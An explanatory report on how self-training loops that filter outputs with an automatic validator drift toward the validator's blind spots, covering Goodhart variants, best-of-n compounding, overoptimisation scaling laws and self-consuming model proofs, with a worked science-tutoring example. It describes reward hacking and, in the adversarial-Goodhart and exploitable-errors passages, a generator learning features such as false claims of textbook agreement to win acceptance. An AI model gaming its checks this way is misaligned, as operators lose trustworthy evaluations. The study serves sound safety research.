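# How self-generated content loops drift toward what their validators miss

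## What a self-generated content loop is, and how Goodhart's law applies to it

A self-generated content loop is a process in which a system produces text, code or answers, scores them with an automatic check, keeps the ones that score well, and uses those to shape what it produces next. Engineers run such loops to train language models, tune the prompts and tools around the models, and search for better programs. The generator produces the candidates, and the validator scores them. The validator can be a second language model, a statistical model of human preferences, a hand-written rule, a suite of software tests or a majority vote. One pass through the loop is called a round.

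The validator is an imperfect substitute for the judgement of the people who run the loop, so it passes some bad work and rejects some good work. Such a mistake does little harm in a one-off check, but in a loop the bad work that passed becomes material for the next round, and over many rounds the output can move toward whatever the validator misses. Researchers mostly call this "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several near-synonyms, including reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming.

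People build these loops anyway, mainly because human judgement is scarce. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note that expert annotation quickly becomes more expensive as a dataset grows. They add that, whatever the budget, a model learns little from its supervisors' feedback once it matches them in a field. The other attraction is that checking an answer often takes less skill than producing one. Interest has grown fast. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% dated from 2026, though the collection is a sample rather than a complete count. Nearly all of these papers use an automatic signal to determine what counts as better, while humans audit the results.

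### One round, step by step

A self-generated content loop might, for example, write explanations for secondary-school science students. Its operators have a few thousand questions, a language model to answer them, and a second language model, the judge, told to accept answers that are correct and clear and reject the rest. They train the first model on the accepted answers and start again.

The round begins when the generator takes in a question, such as "Why does an aeroplane's wing produce lift?", and produces perhaps eight answers. The answers have to differ, because eight copies of the same text would leave nothing to choose between. For this reason, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists variation in quality among the first conditions for improvement.

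In validation, a judge receives the question and one answer and returns a verdict or a number. It works only from this text and has no access to the students.

Selection turns the scored answers into a smaller or reweighted set. The operators might keep every answer the judge accepts, only the highest-scoring answer to each question, or the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question as a pair.

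The update uses that selection to change the system. In the science loop, it changes the generator's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Other loops leave the weights unchanged. A coding agent can save an accepted solution in a memory file for use on the next task. A prompt-tuning script can replace the current prompt with the version that scored highest. A program search can keep its best program and ask the model for variations on it, and a data team can add accepted answers to a dataset that will later train a different model. Chen and colleagues arrange many of these changes by how long they last. A revised answer vanishes when the session ends, whereas changes to prompts, memory and stored skills accumulate indefinitely. Lasting changes matter most here because an error that vanishes with the session cannot affect the next round.

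The operators of the science loop want students to understand lift after reading the answer. That understanding is the target, but the loop doesn't measure it. The judge's verdict is the proxy score. Suppose one of the eight answers says that air passing over the curved top of the wing has farther to go, so it must speed up to rejoin the air below at the trailing edge. This explanation is tidy and popular, but it is false because the two streams don't have to meet again. A judge trained on text full of the same mistake may well pass the answer, which would be a false accept. If the judge rejects a correct answer, perhaps because it is hard to read, that is a false reject.

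The judge's blind spot is the set of bad answers that it passes, such as the false account of lift and others like it. A loop drifts when its proxy score rises or holds steady over successive rounds while the target stalls or falls. For example, the loop has drifted if the judge accepts more answers every month but the students understand no more than they did in the first month.

Wang and colleagues formalize the same distinction by writing r\*(x, y) for what the developers want from output y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward used in training. The difference between the two is the "proxy gap". In their account, replacing human raters with an AI judge moves this gap rather than closing it, because the generator then learns from one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

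### How selected answers change a model

Fine-tuning on selected outputs is the simplest update. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen texts, adjusting the model's weights to make those texts more probable. The science loop uses the accepted answers as those texts and discards the rest. Song and colleagues describe this as giving each answer a weight of 1 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Once accepted, the false account of lift therefore carries the same weight as a correct one.

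Reinforcement learning trains a model with a numerical reward instead of a text to imitate. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The science loop could use the judge's score directly as the reward. Because the generator keeps writing new answers as it changes, it can produce texts that were absent from the first round's sample, including new kinds of bad answer that the judge scores highly.

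Preference training on pairs needs no separate reward model. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each question, DPO takes one preferred and one rejected answer and adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In the science loop, the judge would pick the winner of each pair. Because the signal is purely comparative, training favours the judge's pick even when both answers are wrong.

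KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the loop has moved the generator from its starting point. To compute it, we divide each answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the starting model, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers the current model produces. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. If the judge accepts half of all answers to a question and the generator learns to produce only those, in their original proportions, each accepted answer becomes twice as probable as before, and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

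Reinforcement learning often includes this quantity as a brake. The training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model),

where a larger β holds the generator closer to the reference. Song and colleagues use the previous round's model as the reference, and the ideal result of such an update then multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. So here too, two answers with the same score get the same boost. The brake limits distance and is indifferent to direction: 0.69 nats of clearer prose and 0.69 nats of false aerodynamics look identical to it.

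### The generation-verification gap

All of this is worth the trouble only if selection by the validator improves the material. Song and colleagues gave that condition a measurable form, the generation-verification gap. It is the average true quality of the generator's outputs after the validator has filtered or reweighted them, minus their average true quality before:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

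Here f is the generator, g is the model that checks, and J is the average true quality. û_g is the score g gives, and w turns it into a weight. The gap is zero if g's scores carry no information about quality, and negative if they are misleading.

In their worked example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Of five generated answers, three give the correct $10, one gives $6, and one gives $8 after adding a $2 bonus that the problem doesn't mention. Accuracy is 60%. The checking model accepts two of the correct answers and the one with the bonus. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

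Selection removed the $6 error but raised the share of answers containing the invented bonus from one in five to one in three. The checker cannot detect any of the errors that remain. One pass through the loop can therefore raise accuracy while increasing the share of output with errors the checker misses, and repetition compounds both effects.

The size of the gap depends on which model generates the answers and which checks them. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a range of open models and scored them on tasks with answer keys. On grade-school word problems, with one method of checking, when the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) filtered the answers of the smallest (half a billion), the selected answers scored 24.9 points higher than the unfiltered ones. With the roles reversed, the gap was −4.1 points, meaning the small model's filtering made the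 large model's output worse.

The popular premise that checking is easier than producing also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models had gaps below one point at every size, some of them negative, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little basis for checking an answer about it. Even when checking is mathematically easier than producing, as in sudoku, it may not be easier for a particular model. On four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points from selection, while the smaller models gained essentially nothing.

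When the researchers ran the loop repeatedly on the word problems with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap also fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate across model sizes. These are base models of an older generation, so the figures are dated, but this is the right measurement to ask for. Once the gap is gone, the validator still returns verdicts and the loop still updates the model on them.

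### Goodhart's law in the loop

Central banks had the same problem with money. In the early 1970s they began to guide policy by measures of the money supply that had closely tracked national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this at a conference in Sydney that year. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. According to a first-person account, reposted unsigned on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he meant the remark as a throwaway joke. The account adds that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the central banks had picked.

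Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, turned Goodhart's remark into a rule about measures in general. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about examination performance, gave it the form that people now repeat. FORRT's research-practice glossary quotes her sentence in its entry *Goodhart’s Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the thing people optimise, which this report calls the proxy score. This report uses "target" to mean what people originally wanted.

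Stated that broadly, the law gives no mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four, and all of them can occur in the science loop.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. It models the proxy as the goal plus random noise. Picking the highest scorers then selects lucky answers along with good ones, so the winners are on average worse than their scores suggest. The judge in the science loop may accept an answer on one reading and reject it on the next, so some of the answers it accepts got through by chance. Every inexact measure has this problem. But if the noise is unrelated to the text, the generator can't learn anything from it, and the only effect is that results fall short of their scores.

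Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes outputs far outside the range in which the judge's preference was a good guide to quality. Suppose the judge favours answers that contain an everyday analogy. Among ordinary answers this preference is sensible, because a writer who finds a good analogy has usually understood the subject. But the preference was based on texts with one analogy or none. After six rounds of selection, every answer contains four, and the students can no longer follow the explanation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

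In the causal variant, the operators break the link themselves. For example, they notice that accepted answers tend to close with a short question for the student, so they add a line to the generator's prompt asking for one every time. The closing question used to accompany good answers because careful work produced both. Now careless answers have one too, so the judge accepts more answers and the question no longer distinguishes the careful ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which a teacher drills general test-taking skills and scores on two tests become less correlated.

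The adversarial variant needs a second party with aims of its own. The standard example, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In the science loop, acceptance is the bounty and the generator is the party that responds to it. Under reinforcement learning, the generator might start ending its answers with a claim that they agree with the standard textbook, which doesn't help the student but makes the validator more likely to accept them. Whether a model in training has "aims" is debatable, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it, because training reinforces whatever led to acceptance. For the same reason, the extremal and adversarial cases are hard to distinguish in practice, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect the variants to occur together.

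### Why this is not model collapse

Model collapse, a different and better-known hazard of training on machine-made text, is the loss of variety that sets in when a model is retrained on its own unfiltered output. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) demonstrated it in a simple, small-scale experiment in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*. They trained a language model with about 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 logic expressions that all evaluate to True. They then sampled 10,000 new expressions from it, trained a fresh model on those, and repeated the process for 50 generations. They measured whether the expressions were correct but did not use the results to select training data.

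Correctness dropped by around 20% in the first generation and then recovered, until by the sixth every sampled expression was true. Variety fell, however, and by generation 39 the output had shrunk to a single point. Mixing in fresh real data slowed the decline but did not stop it. A toy model cannot predict how quickly a large one would decline, but it does show the process happening without a validator.

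In an unfiltered loop, nothing outside the loop favors some outputs over others. Common outputs stay common, and rare ones disappear when a sample happens to miss them. Adding a validator pushes the loop toward whatever the validator accepts, so two loops with the same validator are pushed the same way, and their outputs can be varied, fluent and wrong. Fresh human text helps against collapse, the loss of rare outputs, but fresh questions don't fix the validator's blind spot if the same validator judges the answers.

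A filtered loop can also lose variety. Song and colleagues found that over successive rounds, a single answer from their Qwen-1.5 model became more likely to be right, but the chance of finding at least one right answer in a large batch fell. They suspect that the model could not recognise rare kinds of correct answer and so filtered them out. In the science loop, the judge would reject the sound but dense explanation of lift each time it appeared, and after enough rounds the generator would stop producing it.

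## Why repeated selection enlarges what the validator misses

A single round of selection can improve a loop's answers and still raise the share of errors that its validator can't detect. To calculate the effect of many rounds, we can sort the generator's outputs into types and assume that the validator accepts a fixed fraction of each type. We also assume that the generator trains only on the accepted outputs and then reproduces their mix exactly.

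Write s for a type's present share of the output and a for its acceptance rate. Accepted outputs of that type then make up s × a of everything the generator produced. Dividing by the acceptance rate of the output as a whole turns these amounts back into shares that add up to 1:

next share = (s × a) / (sum of s × a over all types).

The divisor is the same for every type, so it has no effect on how any two types compare. Each further round multiplies a type's share by its acceptance rate once more. After T rounds, the share is therefore proportional to

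starting share × a^T.

A small difference in acceptance rates compounds in the same way as a small difference in interest rates.

### The science loop over 32 rounds

Suppose that 60% of the first answers in the science loop are good, and that the judge accepts 90% of these and rejects the rest because they are hard to read. Another 38% of the answers contain errors that the judge usually detects, so it accepts only 10% of these answers. The remaining 2% repeat the false account of lift or give an equally neat false explanation, and the judge accepts them all.

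| Rounds completed | Good answers | Visible errors | Blind-spot errors | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 91.3% | under 0.1% | 8.7% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 78.5% | under 0.1% | 21.5% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 50.7% | under 0.1% | 49.3% | 94.9% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout, but the share of good answers rises for only the first three rounds and then starts to fall. In round 33, blind-spot errors become more common than good answers.

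A type gains share whenever the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. The judge accepts 90% of good answers, and the average at the start is 59.8%, so good answers gain share quickly at first. As the visible errors disappear, the average rises to 89.8% after two rounds and 90.4% after three. The turning point comes when the average passes 90% and good answers start to lose share. By then, apart from a negligible remnant of visible errors, good answers are the type the judge rejects most often.

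Under this rule, the average acceptance rate cannot fall. Each round, it rises by the variance of the types' acceptance rates divided by their mean, a formula that doesn't include quality. It stops rising only when every surviving type has the same rate.

The judge's blind-spot rate, the share of bad answers it passes, also rises, even though the judge itself doesn't change. The rate goes from 14.5% at the start to 98% after three rounds, because almost the only bad answers left are the ones the judge can't detect. If the operators had measured the rate only at launch, their figure would by then be far too low, even in the round where the answers are at their best.

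If the blind-spot errors start out ten times rarer, at 0.2%, they overtake the good answers about 22 rounds later. Halving the judge's false rejects, so that it accepts 95% of good answers, delays the crossover by 34 rounds, to round 67. The takeover depends as much on the judge rejecting good work as on it accepting bad work, though false rejects are easy to dismiss as mere waste.

### When blind-spot errors persist and when they take over

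If the judge instead accepts blind-spot errors 90% of the time, exactly as often as good answers, the visible errors still disappear. Good answers settle at 96.8% and blind-spot errors at 3.2%. Selection no longer favors the blind-spot errors, so the ratio stays at thirty to one, as it was at the start, however long the loop runs.

An error that the validator accepts as often as good work stays in fixed proportion to it, while one that it accepts more often grows relative to good work every round and, under the idealised rule, eventually fills the output, however rare it was at first. A high acceptance rate alone is not enough for an error to take over. If the judge accepted the blind-spot errors 80% of the time, their ratio to good answers would fall by about 11% each round and they would fade away.

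When a validator lacks the information to catch an error, the error tends to persist. A judge that has no information about when a bridge opened will accept the right year and a wrong one about equally often. To take over, an error must also have some quality that makes the judge more likely to accept it than the truth. The false account of lift has such a quality because it is tidier than the true one.

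Real loops depart from this arithmetic in several ways, so the 32 rounds in the example don't predict when a real loop will fail. If a judge always gave the same verdict on a whole type, each acceptance rate would be 0 or 1, and all the selection would happen in the first round. Fractional rates come from judges that give inconsistent verdicts and from new questions on which some good answers are again rejected. A real generator also generalises, so what it learns from accepted answers about wings may change its answers about sails, for better or worse. Operators can also replace the judge.

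### How selection accumulates

Many loops keep only the highest-scoring of several candidates, a method called best-of-n. Repeating it increases selection pressure much faster than the number of candidates suggests. *BOND* (2024), which turns this fact into a training method, states that taking the best of N from a model that already produces best-of-N outputs is the same as taking the best of N² from the original model. In the second round of best-of-8, each candidate is already as good, by the validator's score, as the winner of eight, so the new winner is equivalent to the best of 64. A third round makes it the best of 512, and a fourth the best of 4,096.

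The equivalence is exact only if the generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of winners and the validator's scores stay fixed. Under those conditions, four rounds with eight candidates per question apply as much selection as a single round with 4,096. The starting model would match or beat the average output's score only about once in 4,000 attempts. Operators are unlikely to have checked the validator on many texts that score this high.

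The distance from the starting model grows accordingly. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

One round of best-of-8 selection moves the model about 1.2 nats, and four rounds, which are equivalent to best-of-4,096, move it about 7.3. Operators who compare each model only with its predecessor would measure 1.2 nats every time. Those four measurements would add up to 4.8 nats, well short of the true distance, because every round moves the model in the same direction.

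### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how such pressure affects quality. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

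The proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold reward R followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data; α sets how steeply R climbs at first, and β sets how fast the loss grows. In the best-of-n formula, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Four ideal rounds of best-of-8 fall within that range.

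Larger proxies and more comparisons produced higher gold scores, although a proxy with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the gold reward at a given divergence, though this finding may depend on the experiment's settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so divergences in nats are comparable only between runs of the same method.

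Gao and colleagues show that under the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the true reward lags behind the proxy but never falls, as long as the noise is independent and well behaved. The fall in gold reward must therefore come from another variant or from noise that doesn't meet those conditions.

These experiments are four years old, and they used a frozen proxy in one long optimisation instead of separate rounds. Their gold standard was also a model, so the curves show divergence from the scores of a larger model, which may have blind spots of its own. Later work has extended the result in three ways.

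*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Retraining the validator between rounds helps, up to a point. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation shrank from one iteration to the next as the reward models came closer to the gold standard. The gains began to level off after three iterations, and overoptimisation never went away completely. Restarting each iteration's training from the original model was the most robust choice, but it left less room for improvement.

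The third extension concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The formula takes the lower of two limits on how much a model can gain. Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and that the starting model picks answers without knowing their rewards. No model within K nats of it can then gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The system can therefore do no better than find the best of 2M random draws,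 whose reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M.

So each additional nat of useful distance takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Going from one round of best-of-8 to four adds 6.1 nats, which would take roughly 450 times the data to support. If the operators run the extra rounds against the same validator, they may add the distance without the data needed to benefit from it. The bound flattens at that point, but it only limits the gain and doesn't predict a fall.

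Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The close fit is a little surprising, because real reward models generalise from one answer to another, which the derivation largely leaves out.

### Where an endless loop ends up

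Under the selection rule, a loop with a fixed validator should end with whatever that validator scores highest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. It starts from how people use image generators such as Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each request and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in datasets that train later models.

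In this model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much the user likes x. The next generator trains on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and rescales, which is the same selection rule with e^r(x) in place of the acceptance rate. After t rounds the factor is e^(t × r(x)), exactly what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces when the penalty's weight β is 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one training run with β = 1/10, so repeating the loop weakens the effective penalty even if no one changes a setting.

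Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r(x) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average approaches the maximum value of e^r(x), and the variance goes to zero. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the loop converges to the starting model's distribution restricted to those outputs, so good outputs with slightly lower scores disappear along with the bad ones.

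The proofs assume that the reward never changes, that it has a ceiling which the starting model can at least approach, and that each new generator reproduces its training distribution perfectly. They also take the reward to be whatever criterion selects the outputs, so the "human preferences" in the paper's title are optimised only if humans with those preferences do the selecting. If the science judge selects instead, the same theorem guarantees convergence to the outputs that judge scores highest, which include the false account of lift.

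Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. A second run, closer to what happens by accident, rewarded the classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever that label was. The researchers favoured no class, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes drifted further apart with every round.

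This movement is limited if each round also includes reference data, which can be real data or output from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds a fixed bound if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With two candidates and two parts reference data to one part curated, the bound is 0.69 nats. The average reward still ends up higher than it began. In the CIFAR-10 run with two-thirds real data, the classes stayed roughly equal in size. But the condition is demanding, because with eight candidates more than seven-eighths of the data must come from the reference.

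Reference data holds back wanted changes along with unwanted ones. In the science loop, if half of every round's training data consists of unfiltered answers from the starting model, blind-spot errors level off at about 3%, but visible errors stay near 20% and good answers never exceed 77%. Real data that is better than the starting model's output would improve this tradeoff.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow for raters who disagree and waver in their choices. The loop still converges, but without reference data its end point is unstable, so a slight change in the rewards can lead to a very different one. In the science loop, for example, if the judge accepts 91% of blind-spot errors instead of 90%, those errors take over after about 300 rounds instead of staying at 3% permanently.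 When reference data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the mix, Zhao and colleagues find a single end point, and small changes in the rewards move it only slightly.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ask what happens when some of the people selecting outputs follow a reward other than the true one. The true reward is guaranteed to keep rising as long as the two rewards have a positive covariance across the generator's current outputs, meaning that outputs that score well on one tend to score well on the other. The guarantee fails if the covariance is negative. Because the covariance depends on the current outputs, selection can reverse its sign. In the science loop, the judge's scores correlate positively with quality for the first three rounds and negatively after that.

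A loop can also overshoot the truth without collapsing onto favoured outputs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression, where the generator is a set of coefficients with true values to recover. The verifier has its own estimate of those values and accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to the estimate's prediction. The next model is fitted to the accepted points.

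One round of this reduces the random error that the first model inherited from a small sample, but it also pulls the model toward the verifier's assumptions, which adds bias. When the random error is large and the verifier is fairly accurate, the model improves. Over many rounds, the pull continues while the influence of the original data fades, and the model converges to the centre of the verifier's assumptions, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. The proof of full convergence requires the number of accepted points per round to grow without limit.

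Suppose a coefficient has a true value of 10. The first model, trained on little data, estimates it at 7, and the verifier is centred on 11. Over repeated rounds of selection, the estimate rises past 10 toward 11 and ends with an error of 1. The final model is better than the first but worse than an intermediate one. If the verifier had been centred on 15, the loop would have ended further from the truth than it began.

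Yi and colleagues saw the early gain with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real examples and, for 40 rounds, retrained it on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, its best score was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real examples. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed. They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with a small language model. Its score rose and then levelled off, but the filter compared each summary with a reference summary from the dataset, so this test could confirm the early gain but not the drift caused by a biased verifier.

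### How good the validator has to be

None of these results gives a minimum standard for a validator. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive one for a simplified case: one round of training, unlimited data, two possible labels, and a filter that decides on each example independently. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the share of correct labels that the filter keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps, which is its blind-spot rate. The outcome depends on a breakdown point,

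p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p\* and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. The condition p < p\* is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones among those the filter keeps. The threshold p\* is one half with no filter and 1 with a perfect filter, so with a perfect filter any generator that is sometimes right is good enough.

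The science judge passes this test easily in the first round. It keeps 90% of good answers and 14.5% of bad ones, so p\* is 0.86, and only 40% of the answers are bad. By round 32 its blind-spot rate is nearly 100%, which lowers p\* to 0.47. The judge now fails because 49% of the answers are bad. A favourable p\* at launch applies only to the generator at launch, so operators would have to measure it again as the mix of errors changes. Even if most accepted answers across the whole dataset are good, nearly all those about lift can be wrong.

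Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a model that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. When the model produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct to within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct in only 19.2%, so it often failed to rank a correct one highest. Training on 10 million unfiltered predictions produced a model worse than the generator. With perfect filtering, accuracy nearly doubled, and between those extremes it closely followed p\*.

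A stronger model was not always a better filter. For news summaries written by Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, selection by its successor Llama-3 worked about as well as random choice, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model that beat the generator, though part of that gain may have come from a change in which news articles the new model saw. The measured p\* ranked the two selectors correctly.

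### Loops that train only on rejected answers

Some loops keep accepted outputs out of the training data. In a cascade, a cheap model called the student answers every question, and a validator checks each answer. If the validator rejects it, a more expensive model, the teacher, answers instead. Each rejection gives the operators a question that the student got wrong, or seemed to, and a better answer to train it on. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) calls this a corrective loop. False accepts never become training examples, so they cannot take over by the route in the table, but nothing corrects them either.

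This leads to an error floor. Let q₀ be the student's initial error rate and β₀ the validator's initial blind-spot rate. The student's errors then consist of a visible part, q₀(1 − β₀), and a blind part, q₀β₀. Each round trains away some of the visible part. If the training has no effect on anything else, the visible part shrinks to nothing and the blind part stays where it was. Assuming that the teacher's replacements are correct, the error that reaches users settles at

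final error ≈ q₀β₀.

With 40% of answers wrong and a validator that passes 15% of the wrong ones, the floor is 6%.

Training that removes visible error usually has side effects. Suppose that removing one unit of visible error also removes γ units of blind error, which Rajput and colleagues call spillover. Once the loop has removed all q₀(1 − β₀) of visible error, the final error is q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀). The floor of q₀β₀ is therefore an approximate upper limit on the final error. The derivation assumes that the validator's blind region stays fixed and that users keep asking the same kinds of question.

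The limit no longer holds if the loop also trains on accepted answers, a variant called self-training. The model then learns to imitate false accepts, which enlarges the blind part each round, while spillover shrinks it. The error can end up above or below q₀β₀, depending on which effect is larger.

Rajput and colleagues simulated these loops with a simple classifier choosing among ten categories. Their validator approved everything in one region of the input space and checked the rest with a strong classifier. The student began with an error rate of 0.438 and the validator with a blind-spot rate of 0.764, which gave a predicted floor of 0.33 for the delivered error. After eight rounds, averaged over 20 repetitions, the delivered error had fallen to 0.25 with the corrective loop and 0.30 with self-training. It stayed at 0.33 when the student never trained, and was zero with a perfect validator.

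Both learning loops ended below the prediction because of spillover. The student has one set of weights, so whatever it learned about the categories from rejected items also improved its answers where the validator approved everything. Rajput and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.83, so for each 10 points of visible error the loop removed, it also removed about 8 points of blind error. Self-training lost part of this benefit because it also learned from the false accepts. Rajput and colleagues had expected that this might push the error above 0.33, but it did not.

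This much spillover may be specific to the set-up. The blind region was a random slice of the input space, and the same underlying rule applied inside and outside it, so what was learned outside carried over easily. Corrections on other subjects might help much less with a blind spot that consists of one misconception, such as the false account of lift.

The simulation is also weaker evidence for the floor than it first appears. The loop never trains on the blind region, so its design almost guarantees some floor, as Rajput and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained a comparison student on its wrong answers, using a perfect validator. Before any teacher correction, that student's error rate was 0.283, compared with 0.304 for the student in the corrective loop. The blind spot therefore raised the student's own error rate by only about two percentage points. Most of the 0.25 error came from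 mistakes that a student this simple would probably have made anyway and that the validator then let through.

No one has observed the floor in a run with real language models. The prediction applies to loops that improve the student, but in every corrective loop that Rajput and colleagues tried on real models, training made the student worse.

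## Which validator errors a loop learns to use

In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, the blind spot was a fixed subset of the inputs, so the student's outputs could not change which of its errors fell inside. Most real validators respond to the output itself, so for some validator errors, a generator can learn to write the kind of answer that the validator wrongly accepts.

Random errors have nothing to do with what an answer contains, so the generator can't learn to produce them.

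Systematic errors depend on the question or the answer and recur under the same conditions. The generator can't exploit some of them. For example, if the judge's answer key gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, the judge will misjudge answers to the ethanol question every time, but the generator can't use that mistake to score higher on a question about wings.

A validator error is exploitable when the validator accepts a bad answer because of a feature that the generator can learn to produce, such as a claim that the answer agrees with the standard textbook. The same claim could get bad answers to any question accepted.

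Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in a controlled experiment. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, applied the distinction to 58 studies of automatic validators, mostly in reinforcement learning. They conclude that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce it.

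### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, at random. A good answer then earns 0.9 points on average and a bad one 0.2. A perfect judge would give them 1 and 0, so the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. This gap is the signal factor:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The false-accept rate is the blind-spot rate. The usual training methods compare several answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, but shrinking the gap between the scores of good and bad answers weakens the push toward good ones. When J = 0, good and bad answers earn the same on average, so training doesn't favor either, and when J is negative, bad answers earn more.

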